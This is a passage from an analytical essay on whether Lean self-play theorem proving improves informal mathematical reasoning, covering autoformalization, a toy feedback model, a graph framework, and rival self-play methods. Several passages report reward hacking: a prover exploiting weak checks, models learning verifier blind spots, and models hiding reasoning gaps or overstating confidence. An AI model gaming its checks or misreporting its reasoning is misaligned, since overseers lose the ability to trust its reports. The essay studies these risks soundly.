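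He expected reasoning and translation to improve each other. A system that reasons better can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, so it can formalize more of what it reads. Better translation then gives it more formal statements to learn from.

Szegedy also considered training on formal mathematics alone, which is closer to Lean self-play, but saw serious problems. The system would need a definition of an interesting statement to guide its exploration, and he knew of none. It might develop its own definitions that people couldn't decipher. Someone would also have to formalize each new subject by hand. He concluded that the safest option was to learn from all of human mathematics, most of which exists only in prose. STP and SGS are a compromise, because their conjecturers invent statements but start from problems that people wrote and software translated.

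He listed four ways in which the loop could fail. The first translator might be too weak to start it. A weak filter might let mistranslations into the training data, making later translations worse. The system might fill up with false statements that it can never prove. Or it might master one area of mathematics and never enter another. The third problem has already appeared in LeanWorkbook, which contains many unprovable translations.

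Translation into formal language has improved a great deal since 2022, when *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang et al.) found that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 could produce acceptable translations of most of PutnamBench. But according to slides from the Topos Institute (2026), people still checked and corrected the translations behind the impressive formalization projects of 2025. The slides list checking that a formalization means the same as the original among the open challenges.

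### What a reliable reward leaves open

Lean's verdict on a proof is about as reliable as a training reward can be, but it covers only the statement as written. By convention, Lean gives a divergent infinite sum the value 0, so it would accept a proof that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … = 0, although the sum grows without limit. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which describes a prover from ByteDance's Seed team, reports that the team gave a language model a list of such conventions so that it could reject lemmas affected by them. The paper also reports that the prover had solved trivial or simplified versions of some open problems because the Lean statements were wrong.

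The second premise is true, but an unlimited supply of statements is of little use if a model learns nothing from most of them. A model could state and prove a new sum of two large numbers every second and learn no mathematics from it. SGS needs a guide to steer the conjecturer away from artificially complicated statements, but the guide is a language model whose judgments Lean can't check. Mistaken grades can direct months of computation towards useless theorems, though they won't make Lean accept a false proof.

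The guide also depends on the people who wrote its rubric. Bailey and colleagues expect that a guide that doesn't learn won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the statements that help a solver change as it improves. They suggest training the guide to favour statements that soon lead to solving the target problem. This would tie the guide's grades to Lean's proof checks, though only indirectly, since the solver may solve a target for reasons unrelated to the earlier statement.

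The fourth step goes further than transfer from Lean to mathematical prose, which has exact definitions and a clear standard of proof, unlike most arguments about medicine, law or politics. Szegedy expected that a system able to learn any area of mathematics could also handle any science, but only once that science had a precise formalization. When premises are uncertain or terms are vague, much of the difficulty is deciding what to assume. Lean gives no practice in this because every statement comes with its assumptions.

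Better reasoning would not make a model report its reasoning honestly. Lean's checker stops a model from passing off a failed proof as valid, but in prose the model can present a guess as a derivation, leave out a case it couldn't solve, or claim more confidence than its evidence supports. Lean's reward ignores the chain of thought, so it doesn't discourage any of this, and a model that reasons better may also be better at hiding gaps from its readers. When LongCat-Flash-Prover began exploiting a weakness in its checks, training reinforced the behavior. Developers would have to train and test honesty separately, for example by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

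### A simple model of the feedback loop

A small calculation shows how much difference feedback could make. It is only an illustration, and none of the numbers are measurements. Suppose that Lean training directly produces a formal gain of D. Each unit of formal gain produces t units of informal gain, and each unit of informal gain produces f units of formal gain. If F is the total formal gain and I the total informal gain, then

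$$F = D + fI, \qquad I = tF$$

and substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$F = \frac{D}{1 - tf}$$

With t = 0.2 and f = 0.5, the direct gain of 1 produces 0.2 units of informal gain, which add 0.1 units of formal gain, which lead to another 0.01, and so on. The total is 1.11 times the direct gain. Here are the results for other values of t, with D = 1 and f = 0.5:

| t | Total formal gain | Total informal gain |
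|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.8 | 10.00 | 18.00 |

Gains compound without limit only if tf reaches 1, which would require t = 2 in this example. Transfer can therefore be large and useful without causing runaway improvement. At t = 0.8, most of the formal gain carries over to prose, but the feedback adds only two thirds to the direct gain.

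In reality, t and f would change during training. The value of t is probably low while a general model is still learning Lean's syntax, and could rise once the model writes Lean fluently. The value of f depends on what limits the model, since better ideas help little if it can't turn them into working Lean. Both should eventually fall, because a model that already solves most of the problems within its reach has less to gain.

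A loop that begins above the threshold can still stop if tf declines. Suppose tf starts at 1.2 and shrinks by a fifth on each pass. The formal gains are then 1, 1.2, 1.15, 0.88, 0.54 and so on, which add up to about 5.2. Someone who saw only the first two gains might expect them to keep growing.

The model may also count the same skill twice. If a solver learns to split a problem into cases in Lean and then does so in prose, its informal score rises, but it gains nothing new to bring back to Lean. For that kind of gain, f is close to zero even if prose skills usually help a lot. Feedback requires the informal side to contribute something that Lean practice didn't already teach. In Szegedy's loop, it contributes new material, because a system that understands prose better can learn from more textbooks and papers. Self-play on invented statements doesn't provide such material by default.

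### Theorems as a graph

The feedback model assumes the direct gain D. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (June 2026), Thomas Chen and Zhiyuan Li examine when self-play can keep producing such gains. They treat theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems can be linked only if every prover of the type being trained would succeed about equally often on both. The conjecturer starts from a theorem and moves at random along one of its links.

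Chen and Li make five assumptions:

- There is an initial supply of theorems with known proofs.
- After training on enough theorems from some source, a prover succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small fraction ε of the theorems from that source.
- A prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and well connected. For any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of its members' links lead out of the set.

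Suppose p is 0.8. A prover that succeeds 80% of the time on one theorem must succeed at least 40% of the time on its neighbours, so a few attempts will probably prove a neighbour outside its training data. Training on the new theorem and its proof raises the success rate on similar theorems to 80%, and the next round can move on to that theorem's neighbours.

Their main result is that the number of theorems the prover can reliably prove after t rounds (here t counts rounds, not transfer) is, with high probability, at least

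$$c\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}$$

where c depends on the starting theorems and the graph. The bound grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). For example, if at least a third of the links lead out of any finite set, κ is 3 and the threshold is 1/18, or about 5.6%. With ε at 2%, the bound grows by 7.7% per round and doubles roughly every nine rounds. With ε at 6%, the result guarantees no growth at all.

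The assumptions are strong. The second requires training to work equally well however hard the theorems become, and the third rules out sudden jumps in difficulty between neighbours. The fifth fails even for a simple chain, in which each theorem is linked only to the one before and the one after. If we count two links for each theorem, a stretch of 1,000 theorems has 2,000 links, and only two of them lead outside the stretch. Nobody knows whether real mathematics is as well connected as the fifth assumption requires.

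The result also counts theorems whether or not they are worth proving. Chen and Li point out that a prover could reach exponential growth with increasingly complex arithmetic problems. They therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few links of something the prover already knows. This number is larger when the prover's knowledge is spread over several areas.

Chen and Li also design a conjecturer to increase this spread. It looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the graph. If a theorem has 999 neighbours in its own cluster and three in other clusters, a random conjecturer leaves the cluster in only 0.3% of its moves from that theorem. In the idealized graphs they analyse, the new conjecturer would leave in about 75%. It is a theoretical counterpart to the guide in SGS, but it relies on the graph's structure instead of a language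 model's output. Their paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a real prover.

The framework is confined to the formal language. Every point in the graph is a formal statement, and every step of growth depends on a verifier that accepts or rejects a proof. Chen and Li suggest that it could apply to other domains with a verifier, but no comparably reliable verifier exists for prose proofs.

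Adding prose problems to the graph would not solve this. A link between a Lean theorem and its prose version requires every prover to do about equally well on both, but general models often find the proof in prose and fail in Lean. Specialized provers may do the opposite. Drawing the link anyway would assume transfer, so the framework can't be used as evidence for it.

### Self-play without Lean

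Transfer from Lean matters less if models can more directly improve their reasoning in natural language. Several methods already use self-play outside Lean, and they differ in how they decide which answers are right.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model invents short Python programs with inputs, and running them gives the outputs. The model then solves three kinds of exercise based on these programs. For a program that doubles a number and adds 1, it might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program after seeing a few inputs and outputs. The computer checks the answers, as in Lean self-play.

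*Absolute Zero* reports gains on mathematics as well as coding benchmarks, although the training contains no mathematics problems. This is the closest parallel to the transfer that Lean self-play would need to improve mathematical reasoning in natural language. But the main models are from the Qwen2.5 family, whose mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards, so it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from the model solving its own exercises.

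In R-Zero (2025), a model generates both its own questions and its own answers, with no outside check. The method treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This works when the model is usually right, but if it makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, training reinforces the mistake. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which describes R-Zero as the first method of this kind, modifies it by showing the question writer a few human examples and mixing human questions into the training.

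Bailey and colleagues criticize R-Zero and *Absolute Zero* for rewarding a question based only on how often the solver succeeds. They argue that over long runs this causes the same collapse into needless complexity they saw in Lean without a guide, and that existing methods stop improving as a result. If so, the problem is not specific to Lean, and a better verifier alone would not solve it.

Short runs can still produce gains. *MM-Zero* (2026) applied self-play without outside data to models that process images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds, and it was still rising after five. Five rounds give little evidence of whether the improvement would last.

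DeepSeekMath-V2 is a stronger rival. It was trained to write prose proofs using rewards from a learned verifier. *Seed-Prover 1.5* cites DeepSeekMath-V2's near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition, which is direct evidence that a model can become very good at prose proofs without a reward from Lean. The method also trains the skill people want, including explanation, whereas Lean self-play trains a related skill and depends on transfer.

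A learned verifier's mistakes matter most on problems that the model rarely solves. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. If half of the model's proofs are valid, about 90% of the accepted proofs are valid. If only 5% are valid, the verifier accepts 4.75% of all proofs correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so two thirds of the rewards go to invalid proofs. In Lean, an accepted proof is reliable no matter how rarely the model succeeds.

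The verifier may therefore have to improve as fast as the model it grades. The model can also learn which flaws the verifier misses, so the verifier can make more errors on the model's proofs than tests on ordinary proofs would suggest. As a reason for optimism, Bailey and colleagues note that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly. Self-play can work with imperfect verification, but nobody has established how good the verification must be for long runs.

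### Is formal proving still worth its cost?

*Seed-Prover 1.5*, a paper from ByteDance's Seed team, asks whether formal proving is still "a viable and valuable path" when models can write rigorous proofs in prose. It contrasts DeepSeekMath-V2's Putnam result with that of AlphaProof, which solved 56% of PutnamBench using about 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). The comparison is rough, because DeepSeekMath-V2's score comes from a single competition and AlphaProof's from problems set between 1962 and 2024.

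Their answer is yes. Besides its potential use in mathematics, they value Lean as an environment where a model can explore freely and train at large scale on reliable feedback. Their own prover supports this for formal mathematics. Over more than 1,000 steps of RL, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. It also became more efficient, as the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10.

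The compute required has also fallen. The full system solved 580 of PutnamBench's 660 problems (87.9%) with a budget of 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours.

Much of the system works in natural language, though. One language model writes a proof in natural language, another turns it into a Lean sketch with unproved lemmas, and the Lean prover tries to prove them. During training, the sketch writer's reward also depends on language models, which check whether each lemma is true and judge whether the sketch makes the problem easier. The Seed team found language models more efficient than a formal prover at rejecting false lemmas.

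Without the other two models, the Lean prover solved 359 of the PutnamBench problems. The full system's advantage comes partly from a larger search, but it also fits the evidence that prose proofs can help with Lean. In the feedback model, this is evidence about f, not t. The Seed team reports no test of whether Lean training improved the prose prover, and its argument for formal proving doesn't depend on it.

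### If transfer is strong, weak or absent

If transfer were strong, developers could use Lean self-play to improve a model's informal mathematics without new human solutions or graders. They would have good reason to spend more on conjecturers and proof checking, and the shortage of difficult problems with reliable answers would limit progress less. Outsiders could also find it harder to predict a model's abilities from its training data, since training only on Lean might make it better at tasks in prose. They would need to test the model's informal reasoning and honesty after such training, even if its developers intended only to build a better prover.

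If transfer is weak, the case for Lean depends on how efficiently self-play produces formal gains. If t is 0.2, a model needs five units of formal gain to produce one unit of informal gain, ignoring feedback. Lean self-play is then the better way to improve reasoning in prose only if a unit of formal gain takes less than a fifth of the resources needed for a unit of gain from training on prose directly. That could happen where learned verifiers have become too unreliable to reward the right proofs. Otherwise, self-play would be a supplement, and it might be more efficient to use Lean's verdicts to label prose steps, as LeanPRM does.

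Without transfer, self-play could still produce better Lean provers. Such a prover could help answer questions in prose if another model translated the question accurately and explained the result. The improvement would be limited to questions that have a precise formal version and that the model can translate, which makes Szegedy's emphasis on autoformalization more relevant than the hope that reasoning skills will carry over by themselves.

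If transfer is negative, developers could keep the prover and the general model separate, or mix prose into the training to limit the damage. Both options have drawbacks, but neither prevents a system from using the two abilities together.
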